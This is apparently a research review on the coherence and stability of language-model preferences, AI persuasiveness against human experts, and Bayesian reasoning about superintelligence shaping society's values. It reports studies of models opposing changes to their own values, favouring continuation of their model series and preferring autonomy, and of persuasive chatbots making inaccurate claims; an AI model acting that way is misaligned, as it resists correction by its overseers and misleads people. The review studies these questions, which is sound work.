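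Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a scale to a fixed list of choices. They tested whether preferences extend sensibly to slightly different options. For example, a model that chooses a treaty that slows deforestation over a new concert hall should also choose a treaty that stops it. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

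Across 16 set-ups, models passed only 59.5 per cent of these comparisons on average. They ordered the versions correctly about 97 per cent of the time when comparing them directly, so they had not misunderstood the ladders. Scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom. Larger models did not reliably score higher. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25, 54 and 41 per cent of comparisons with reasoning switched off, and 58, 74 and 59 per cent with it on.

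The test is strict, because one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, a model would pass only about 61 per cent of comparisons. The test can also be too generous, since a model that made the same choice in every version would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 80 per cent, but its choices also changed unusually little between versions. Three sizes of one model are too few to overturn a trend across 23 models, especially if OpenAI trained the smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones. Still, Ajayi and colleagues show that a model can look coherent on a fixed list and become inconsistent when the options change slightly.

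### The same choices in different tasks

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between abstract states of the world, but such choices come up when they ask it to write something. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay the same when the choice is part of a writing task. They presented the same pairs of options in four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script) and in a neutral version. Five models made over 1.2 million choices in total and could reason briefly before each one.

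In the first test, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from life expectancy to which country has "better vibes". Trhlik and colleagues then compared each model's results between each pair of contexts on each trait, making 60 comparisons per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, changed its choices significantly in 33 of them, more than any other model. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 15. The larger Llama model did so in 22, or 37 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

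Five models are too few to show that capability causes sensitivity to context. A more capable model may just be better at identifying what a task requires. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that context dependence will disappear as models improve.

The second test repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Most models ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, whatever they were writing. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions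 when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair. The typical difference between two contexts was about 1.55-fold. Random variation in the choices would push both figures above 1 even if context had no effect, and a ratio becomes unreliable when one of the utilities is close to zero. Trhlik and colleagues did not establish whether a context changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted to read.

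The preferences that stayed stable are also the least useful for a forecast. Few people would expect an AI to favour nuclear war over a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so we learn little about how a model would shape society from finding that it prefers the cure. Rankings were least stable for animal welfare, human life and the AI's own preservation, which matter far more to how a superintelligence might treat people.

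### Preferences among sources of information

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for preferences that affect what users see. The models compared pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and chose which met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to share them, so asking a second assistant might not correct the first one's bias. Instructing the models to disregard the source had little effect. When models chose among real articles, the outlet mattered more than the content, which complicates earlier findings about their political lean.

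Some of these preferences changed with the subject in a sensible way. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the paper was about health and 19 per cent when it was about computer vision. A preference for relevant expertise would explain both figures, and it could be stable even though the preference for the journal is not. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when the service was identified by name, but only 53 per cent when it was identified by its X handle.

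Models' stated preferences about sources often didn't match their choices. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but outlets with more followers when it picked stories. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar gap. In research it reviews, models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model can rank an outcome high in forced choices without working any harder to bring it about, but a superintelligence would have to work towards the outcomes it preferred to steer society.

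### Traits absorbed from fictional characters

Even a preference that affects behaviour may have a trivial cause. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave finished models further training on short stories about people. In 100 of the 6,000 stories in one set, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, up from 0.3 per cent before, and in none in which the user stayed polite.

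In another set of stories, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work, though they never said so. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered an alternative. The models also took on more from characters who resembled an AI assistant, such as helpful rather than dismissive ones, and more from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters elsewhere.

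A developer could therefore give a model preferences that nobody chose, through text that never mentions AI. But the effect of any particular story is probably smaller in ordinary training than in the experiments, because the stories made up all of the experiments' final training. In ordinary training, 100 stories would be a tiny part of the text.

### One developer's models across versions

Most models seem to stay fairly consistent over a few weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same presidential actions repeatedly. After 25 days, scores from Gemini and the Claude models differed from their own earlier scores by 0.46 to 0.62 points, and from other models' scores on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) repeated a set of online shopping choices after about two months. Claude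 Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 chose much as before, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had become more likely to pick products in the top row of the page.

A product's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

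New versions can bring much larger changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus judge the same 24 research papers. When both were told that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 rated 92 per cent of the papers highly enough to accept, compared with 12 per cent for Opus 5.5. Changing the instructions or the software around the model moved any one model's figure by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. Strictness in reviewing is hardly a deep value, but a conference that relied on Claude would have become much stricter by upgrading.

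Other studies have found traits that weakened or reversed:

- Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, added "right?" to the end of statements. Earlier models became more likely to agree with the statement, and later ones less likely.
- *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that OpenAI's chat models went from wordier than GPT-4o to much terser between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.
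- *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared older and newer models from four companies on unwanted traits such as sycophancy. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons.

The last of these studies also found that Anthropic's oldest model showed less of one kind of sycophancy than most other companies' newest models. A company's approach to training may therefore be more durable than the traits of any single version.

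Models of different sizes in the same family can also disagree. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models how likely various travellers were to fly to each of 300 airports. Each model's top choices were consistent when the researchers repeated the question. But Llama models of different sizes seldom agreed on the five most likely destinations, and their answers differed from each other more than any one model's answers changed when the researchers reworded the question.

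Developers publish some evidence about preferences in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a test in which models chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600, according to the online summary *Task Preferences*. In every model tested, the helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty of the tasks best predicted its choices. Mythos Preview was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. Trhlik and colleagues add that, according to the card, preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

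Anthropic trains its models to prefer helpful and harmless tasks, so the persistence of these preferences across models may only show that the company's aims have stayed the same. The preference for autonomy is more interesting for a forecast because it was new in a more capable model, but evidence from one model is not enough to establish a trend.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz writes that the model endorsed its constitution about as much as other recent Claude models did, but he suspects it has also become better at giving the right answers to test questions. He made a related complaint in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, that an earlier version answered questions about its own welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. If he is right, the answers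 could be stable across versions because the models were consistently trained to give them.

### Two readings of context dependence

On one reading of these results, models have no stable preferences to extrapolate. If a model's view of a human life depends on whether it is writing an essay or a video script, and the next version may judge the same material quite differently, then today's preferences are a poor guide to those of a system built years from now.

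The other reading is that models have structured dispositions, meaning that their choices vary with context in a regular way, and that these dispositions could become firmer. Trhlik and colleagues found that, compared with their own averages, all five models leaned towards countries of the Global South in video scripts and towards the Global North in the neutral context. The choice of medical journals for medical papers shows the same kind of regularity.

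Some evidence suggests that preferences become firmer too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) placed Qwen models on a map of ten basic human values used in psychology, and later and larger models formed tighter clusters. Reasoning also made every size of GPT-5.4 more coherent in the ladder test.

But comparisons between generations can mislead if the newer models are also larger. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a colour or a dance, and the major providers' newest models gave more conventional answers than their oldest. When the researchers compared only models of a similar class, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

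The second reading fits the behaviour of individual models better, because changes of context had much larger effects than rewording or random variation. However, it gives less support to a forecast about superintelligence. A tight cluster shows that one model is consistent, but the next version's cluster may be equally tight and centred elsewhere. A superintelligence would also act in situations nobody has tested, such as managing an economy, and knowing how a model's choices differ between Reddit posts and school essays may not help much in predicting its choices there.

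### Whether a superintelligence would have one set of preferences

The classical argument that capable agents tend towards coherence is that agents with incoherent preferences can be made to lose resources. Suppose an AI would pay $1 million to swap a data centre in Japan for one in Chile, another million to swap Chile for Norway, and another to swap Norway for Japan. After three trades it has the data centre it started with and $3 million less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, because a rival could repeat the trades until the AI had nothing left. An AI that noticed the problem would have a reason to correct its preferences, and one that never noticed would lose resources to more consistent competitors. An agent that has no such cycles and can compare every pair of outcomes behaves as if it were following a single ranking. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found is consistent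 with this argument.

The argument is limited because a money pump works only if someone offers the right trades in the right order and the agent forgets what it has already paid. An AI could refuse the third trade without working out a complete ranking of everything else. Competition also mainly discourages inconsistencies that put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that weighs human lives differently in essays and news reports may never be worse off for it, so competition would not remove the difference.

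Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, hypothesizes that a superintelligence might never have a single ranking of outcomes. It might instead have several, each coherent by itself, and switch between them depending on context. For example, it might put equal treatment above speed when running a hospital, but do the opposite when directing flood relief. A single ranking could still describe this behavior if the context were part of each outcome, so that "speed in a flood" and "speed in a hospital" counted as different outcomes. But if every new situation counted as a new outcome, the ranking couldn't predict what the AI would do in a new situation. Perrier has no measurements of such a system.

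He also points out that an advanced AI might copy itself, split, or merge with other systems. Thousands of copies working under different instructions could develop different preferences. Whether the superintelligence was coherent would then depend on which copies counted as part of it.

A superintelligence might also rewrite itself, which could make its preferences more or less stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions over 54 runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model and were there from the first rewrite. But Gemini kept replacing one persona with another and did not settle on a distinctive set of values. These results are only suggestive, because rewriting a page of instructions is a much smaller change than redesigning a neural network.

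Whether a system would try to pass its preferences on may depend on training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested models trained to identify with their own model series. When choosing what to keep, they retained the option of continuing that series in 78 to 99 per cent of responses, compared with 1 to 70 per cent for the same models without that training. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes to their values. These were answers to hypothetical questions, but a more powerful system that acted on the same preference might protect whatever values it had when it became able to, including any it had picked up by accident.

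A superintelligence could be perfectly coherent without sharing the preferences of today's models, because coherence only requires preferences to be consistent with each other. An AI that always favoured small towns over large cities would be as coherent as one that always favoured the reverse.

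## Whether influence grows with capability

If AI becomes more persuasive as it becomes more capable, a future AI could have much more influence than today's models even if it shared none of their preferences. Researchers have tested for this link mainly by instructing models of different sizes to persuade people and comparing the results. They measure size by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) or by training compute (the amount of calculation used in training).

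### Larger models

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved readers' views by 5.8 percentage points. The effect rose by about 2.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count).

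Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters increases a model's persuasiveness as much as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion, a pattern the researchers call "sharply diminishing returns". Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models of the time, which were probably far larger.

Larger models seemed to have an advantage mostly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer clearly predicted how persuasive a model was. The leading models already had perfect scores for completing the task, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of short messages to level off soon. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it less reliable than the main result.

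*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that larger models were also more persuasive in conversation. Their effect rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). Differences in the final training companies give their models can hide the effect of size, so the researchers also gave a set of open models identical chat training. These models gained 1.83 points per tenfold increase. For models with the companies' own final training, the gain was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so size did not reliably predict how persuasive they were.

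Both studies fitted a straight line to the logarithm of size, although one emphasizes diminishing returns and the other reliable gains. With such a fit, how fast persuasion improves depends on how fast compute grows. If leading developers increased compute tenfold every two years, a gain of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase would amount to about 0.8 pp a year.

### Training, prompts and personal data

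A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how developers trained it after pretraining. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute. Grok 3 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, by outside estimates, but shifted people's opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 points for the newer GPT-4o.

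The researchers also tried to train models to be persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 pp to the effect of open models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama went from about 6 pp to 9 pp, matching the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the most capable model.

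Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1 point. This is some evidence against Amodei's fear of an AI that persuades people by knowing their daily lives. But the models had only a short statement of the person's view and, in some versions, a few facts such as age and political party, which is much less than an assistant would know after talking to someone for years.

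The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and prompt would shift people's opinions by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. Among people who disagreed at the start, the estimate is 26.5 points. About 30 per cent of the factual claims in these most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

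### Trials against expert humans

In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the opinion trials, each person discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a human or an AI, without being told which. The researchers compared the shifts in opinion with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
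|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

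The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own round of the trials, while the other rows use the AI's average across rounds.

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed people's views, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could be due to chance.

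### The source of AI's advantage

The AI usually replied with 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI that had to match the debaters' speed and message length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned were about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood dropped by about half as much. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it supplied, rather than from charm or sympathy.

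The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People were very poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

The experiment restricted speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The restricted AI's conversations also averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it wrote about a quarter more words in total. An AI limited to the same number of turns might have lost.

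If AI's advantage comes mainly from supplying more information, a superintelligence may not be able to increase it much further. Reading six replies of 294 words at 240 words a minute takes more than seven minutes, over half of a typical 14-minute conversation. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 percentage points. If each further tripling added about the same, the next 4.2 points would take a total of about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds. A more capable system would have to choose better information instead of supplying more, and the trials don't measure how much that would add.

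### Donations, advertisements and shopping

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

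In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp. When participants in the charity trial received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

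Campaigns also persuade people with advertisements, which cost much less per person than trained canvassers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. Chatbots raised the share who opposed a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 points for a video. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video's screen blank, so the researchers used an adjusted result from an earlier study instead.

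The immigration video lasted no more than a minute but had two thirds of the chatbots' effect. The typical participant exchanged seven messages with a chatbot, and a campaign has to consider how many people will do that compared with how many will watch an advertisement.

An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. That is plausible, but persuasiveness didn't closely track capability across the models they tested. When Grok 4 came out, xAI reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad expert-level exam. Yet Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive model in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

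Other results from Chen and colleagues don't fit the account based on information, and suggest that supplying more of it doesn't make every model more persuasive. Instructions to use facts and evidence raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 pp to 20.3 pp but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 pp to 11.0 pp. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, were associated with larger shifts. The researchers didn't assign these techniques at random, so chatbots may have suggested a petition mainly to people who were already being persuaded.

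Instructions also mattered far more than the choice of model when people were shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, not significantly more than the 22.4 per cent who did with an ordinary search page. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one. They found no significant differences between the five models they used.

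### Two forecasts from the same data

Suppose five models have the effects in the third column below. Let *x* be the number of tenfold increases in compute since the smallest model. Two simple formulas fit the data:

- straight line: effect = 4.5 + 1.5*x*
- levelling curve: effect = 12 − 8 × 0.7ˣ

On the line, the effect grows by 1.5 percentage points with every tenfold increase, close to the gain measured in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. On the curve, each tenfold increase adds 30 per cent less than the one before, and the effect never passes 12 percentage points.

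| Compute, relative to the smallest model | *x* | Illustrative result | Straight line | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.2 pp | 4.5 pp | 4.0 pp |
| 10 | 1 | 6.0 pp | 6.0 pp | 6.4 pp |
| 100 | 2 | 7.9 pp | 7.5 pp | 8.1 pp |
| 1,000 | 3 | 9.2 pp | 9.0 pp | 9.3 pp |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10.2 pp | 10.5 pp | 10.1 pp |
| 10,000,000 | 7 | Unknown | 15.0 pp | 11.3 pp |

The line and the curve both come within 0.4 percentage points of every result, so most experiments could not distinguish them. But for a model with a thousand times more compute than the largest one, the line predicts a further gain of 4.5 points and the curve predicts 1.3.

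*Evidence of a log scaling law* tested for this kind of bend by adding quadratic and cubic terms to its straight line, and neither improved the fit significantly. The test can't rule out a bend that begins just beyond the largest model. For a model ten times larger, the two formulas would differ by 1.3 percentage points, which a trial with several thousand people in each group could probably detect.

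Even on the straight line, where each tenfold increase adds 1.5 percentage points, an effect of 50 points would require a model about 26 tenfold increases beyond the largest in the example, far larger than anyone could build. A forecast of overwhelming persuasion therefore has to rest on something outside this trend, such as better training or a technique that no current model uses. Neither formula could predict a jump from such a change. A superintelligence might also differ from today's models in ways that compute doesn't measure.

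### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

AI is already more persuasive than experts in short text conversations. People disagree about whether a superintelligence could outdo human persuaders as decisively as a modern chess program beats a human champion.

Sceptics doubt that extraordinary persuasive talent exists even among people. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and few repeated the feat somewhere very different. A successful salesperson may owe more to finding interested customers and making many attempts than to any special gift. In some activities, skill also helps only up to a point. Nobody can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, while chess leaves room for huge differences in ability. Persuasion may be closer to noughts and crosses, because people's reactions are hard to predict and they resist when they suspect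 manipulation. Humans have also been persuading each other throughout their evolution, so they may already be near the limit.

The trials against experts give the sceptics some support, because human talent varied little in them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation between individual persuaders of the same type was only about 0.7 percentage points. Even the best person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about 4 points below the AI's. But people may perform alike because they all type slowly, so the small variation doesn't show how persuasive a machine could be.

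Others reply that a slight advantage is enough if an AI can use it on a large enough scale. Suppose a campaign's canvassers hold 600,000 conversations in a month, while an AI holds 30 million. At the rates in the trials, a conversation moves a person an average of 6.9 points with a canvasser and 12.8 with the AI. The AI's total effect is about 93 times as large. Its greater skill accounts for a factor of less than 2 and its greater reach for a factor of 50, so an AI no more persuasive than the canvassers would still have 50 times their effect.

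This is a strong argument against the idea that AI would be harmless if its skill were limited, but its reach is limited too. Few people may want a 14-minute conversation about policy unless they are paid, and rival campaigns can also use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides depend on the same company's model, that company could affect the result by deciding which positions the model can be used to argue for.

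A third view puts more weight on trust than on rhetoric. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, and rejects the common picture of a salesman trying to win someone over. In its account, the danger is that people won't notice when something is wrong or won't look into it. A minister whose assistant has been right about 200 decisions has little reason to spend a week checking the next one.

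Lyndon Johnson gained much of his power as leader of the Senate's Democrats in the 1950s by arranging deals that other senators wanted, including exchanges of committee seats. The senators didn't have to like him or find him eloquent. An AI that understood what thousands of officials wanted could arrange far more deals and become just as hard to do without.

The view based on trust gives the best reason to expect influence to grow with capability, because more capable systems will almost certainly be more useful, whether or not persuasive skill has a low limit. But the experiments can't test this view well, because participants talked to an unfamiliar model with no record of giving them good advice. Researchers could give two groups an assistant for a month, with advice that is right nearly every time for one group and two thirds of the time for the other. Both assistants would then recommend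 the same plan, which has a hidden flaw. If the group with the more reliable assistant checked the plan less and accepted it more often, that would show that a record of good advice had made people easier to mislead.

### Whether default influence grows too

In all the trials of larger models and expert humans, the models were told to persuade. In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark concludes from the trials against experts that if AI can out-persuade people, whoever controls it can change society. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude models were the strongest persuaders in those trials. His conclusion is about the aims of the people who control AI, not any aims the models might have.

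None of these studies measures whether default influence grows with capability. *DeliberationBench* can't show a trend either, because its six models were all leading models from about the same period.

Influence may grow with capability. Even a model that nobody has told to persuade supplies facts, and a more capable one will probably supply more relevant facts and earn more trust. But a model answering a neutral question may give good arguments for both sides, whereas a model arguing for one side picks facts that support it. Better answers to neutral questions could therefore change more individual minds without moving average opinion. A more capable model might also give more balanced answers, which would reduce its net effect.

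The identically trained open models from *The Levers of Political Persuasion* would be good for testing whether larger models influence people more when they aren't instructed to persuade. Researchers could measure each model's lean on a set of policies, have people ask models of different sizes about those policies, and compare changes in opinion with those of a control group. If larger models moved people further towards the models' lean, even when that lean was no stronger than a smaller model's, influence would grow with size even without the instruction. If people ended up better informed but larger models produced no larger net shift in opinion, the gains in instructed persuasion would be a poor guide to what a more capable model does unasked.

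## How far the evidence should move a forecast

How much a finding about today's chatbots should change a forecast depends on what the forecast claims. A useful claim to test is that a superintelligence's own dispositions will shift a society's values beyond what its users and owners ask for.

To make the hypothesis testable, suppose that a superintelligence comes into wide use and researchers ask a random sample of people the same questions about values every year for 20 years. They might ask how much people owe to strangers, or whether tradition should count for more than personal choice. The researchers also test the system's own leanings and record what its owners and users tell it to do. The hypothesis is true if average answers move at least 5 percentage points towards the system's leanings and neither the owners' instructions nor the users' requests explain the move. The 5-point threshold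 is arbitrary, but without a threshold almost any change would confirm the hypothesis.

The hypothesis covers a shift in people's values that the AI causes by any route, including laws or schools. It would be false if the AI took control but left those values as they were, even though society had changed enormously.

### Bayes' rule with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A forecaster who gives the hypothesis a 40 per cent chance has odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. After a finding:

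- new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Nobody has measured the probabilities in the likelihood ratio, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the probability that today's chatbots influence people by default is 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.75 if it is false. The second number is high because a chatbot can influence people without any stable preference, for example by supplying facts or repeating a word that raters happened to like. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, which raises the odds from 0.67 to 0.8 and the probability from 40 to about 44 per cent.

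A finding with a probability of 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and raise the forecast to about 77 per cent. One such finding could be that several generations of models, trained on different data, keep pushing users towards the same value even when the models' owners instruct them not to. Researchers might easily fail to find this even if the hypothesis is true, but they would seldom find it if the hypothesis is false.

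| Starting probability | After a likelihood ratio of 1.2 | After a likelihood ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 36% |
| 40% | 44% | 77% |
| 80% | 83% | 95% |

Much of the dispute about today's effects is over the figure of 0.75, the probability that chatbots would influence people even without durable values. Someone who thinks such influence would be rare might use 0.3 instead, and the finding would then raise the forecast from 40 to 67 per cent. Someone who thinks any popular chatbot would influence people might use 0.9 whether or not it had durable values, and the forecast would then stay at 40 per cent.

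Finding no default influence at all would have been more informative. With the original numbers, that finding has a probability of 0.1 if the forecast outcome occurs and 0.25 if it doesn't, so it would have cut the forecast from 40 to 21 per cent.

### Why ten studies don't count ten times

Ten studies that all find default influence test the same fact, so we should not multiply the forecast's odds by 1.2 for each one. Doing so would give a likelihood ratio of 6.2 and wrongly raise the forecast from 40 to about 80 per cent. Once a few good studies have established that chatbots influence people by default, the next one will probably find it again whether or not the hypothesis about superintelligence is true. Even if perfect studies made the fact certain, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. Further studies therefore add almost nothing to the forecast, although they make us more confident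 about chatbots.

Studies can also share the same faults. Many of the experiments on political opinion used paid American participants and measured their views straight after a conversation. If paid participants are unusually attentive, those experiments may all overstate the effect, and another of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

Testing several models in one study helps less than it seems to. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then compared their errors with the actual outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If *n* sources have errors of similar size and an average correlation of *r*:

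- effective number of independent sources = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent sources, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much as 2.1. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

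Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes, so a study that tests only the leading models may have the least independent sample.

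These results concern facts and forecasts rather than values, but they are still a reason to count the six models in *DeliberationBench* as far fewer than six pieces of evidence. But similarity between models also makes the forecast more plausible, because the influence of similar assistants is less likely to cancel out and so more likely to have a large effect on society.

A null result can also be weak evidence. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than expected if people were getting closer to the truth. But the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. It would produce a null result about 77 per cent of the time if that influence existed and 95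 per cent of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.81, so someone who had given the influence a 50 per cent chance should lower that only to about 45 per cent.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters made errors similar to the models', though this comparison covered only five subject areas. The models may have learned those errors from people. A resemblance between people and models therefore doesn't by itself show that the models influenced anyone.

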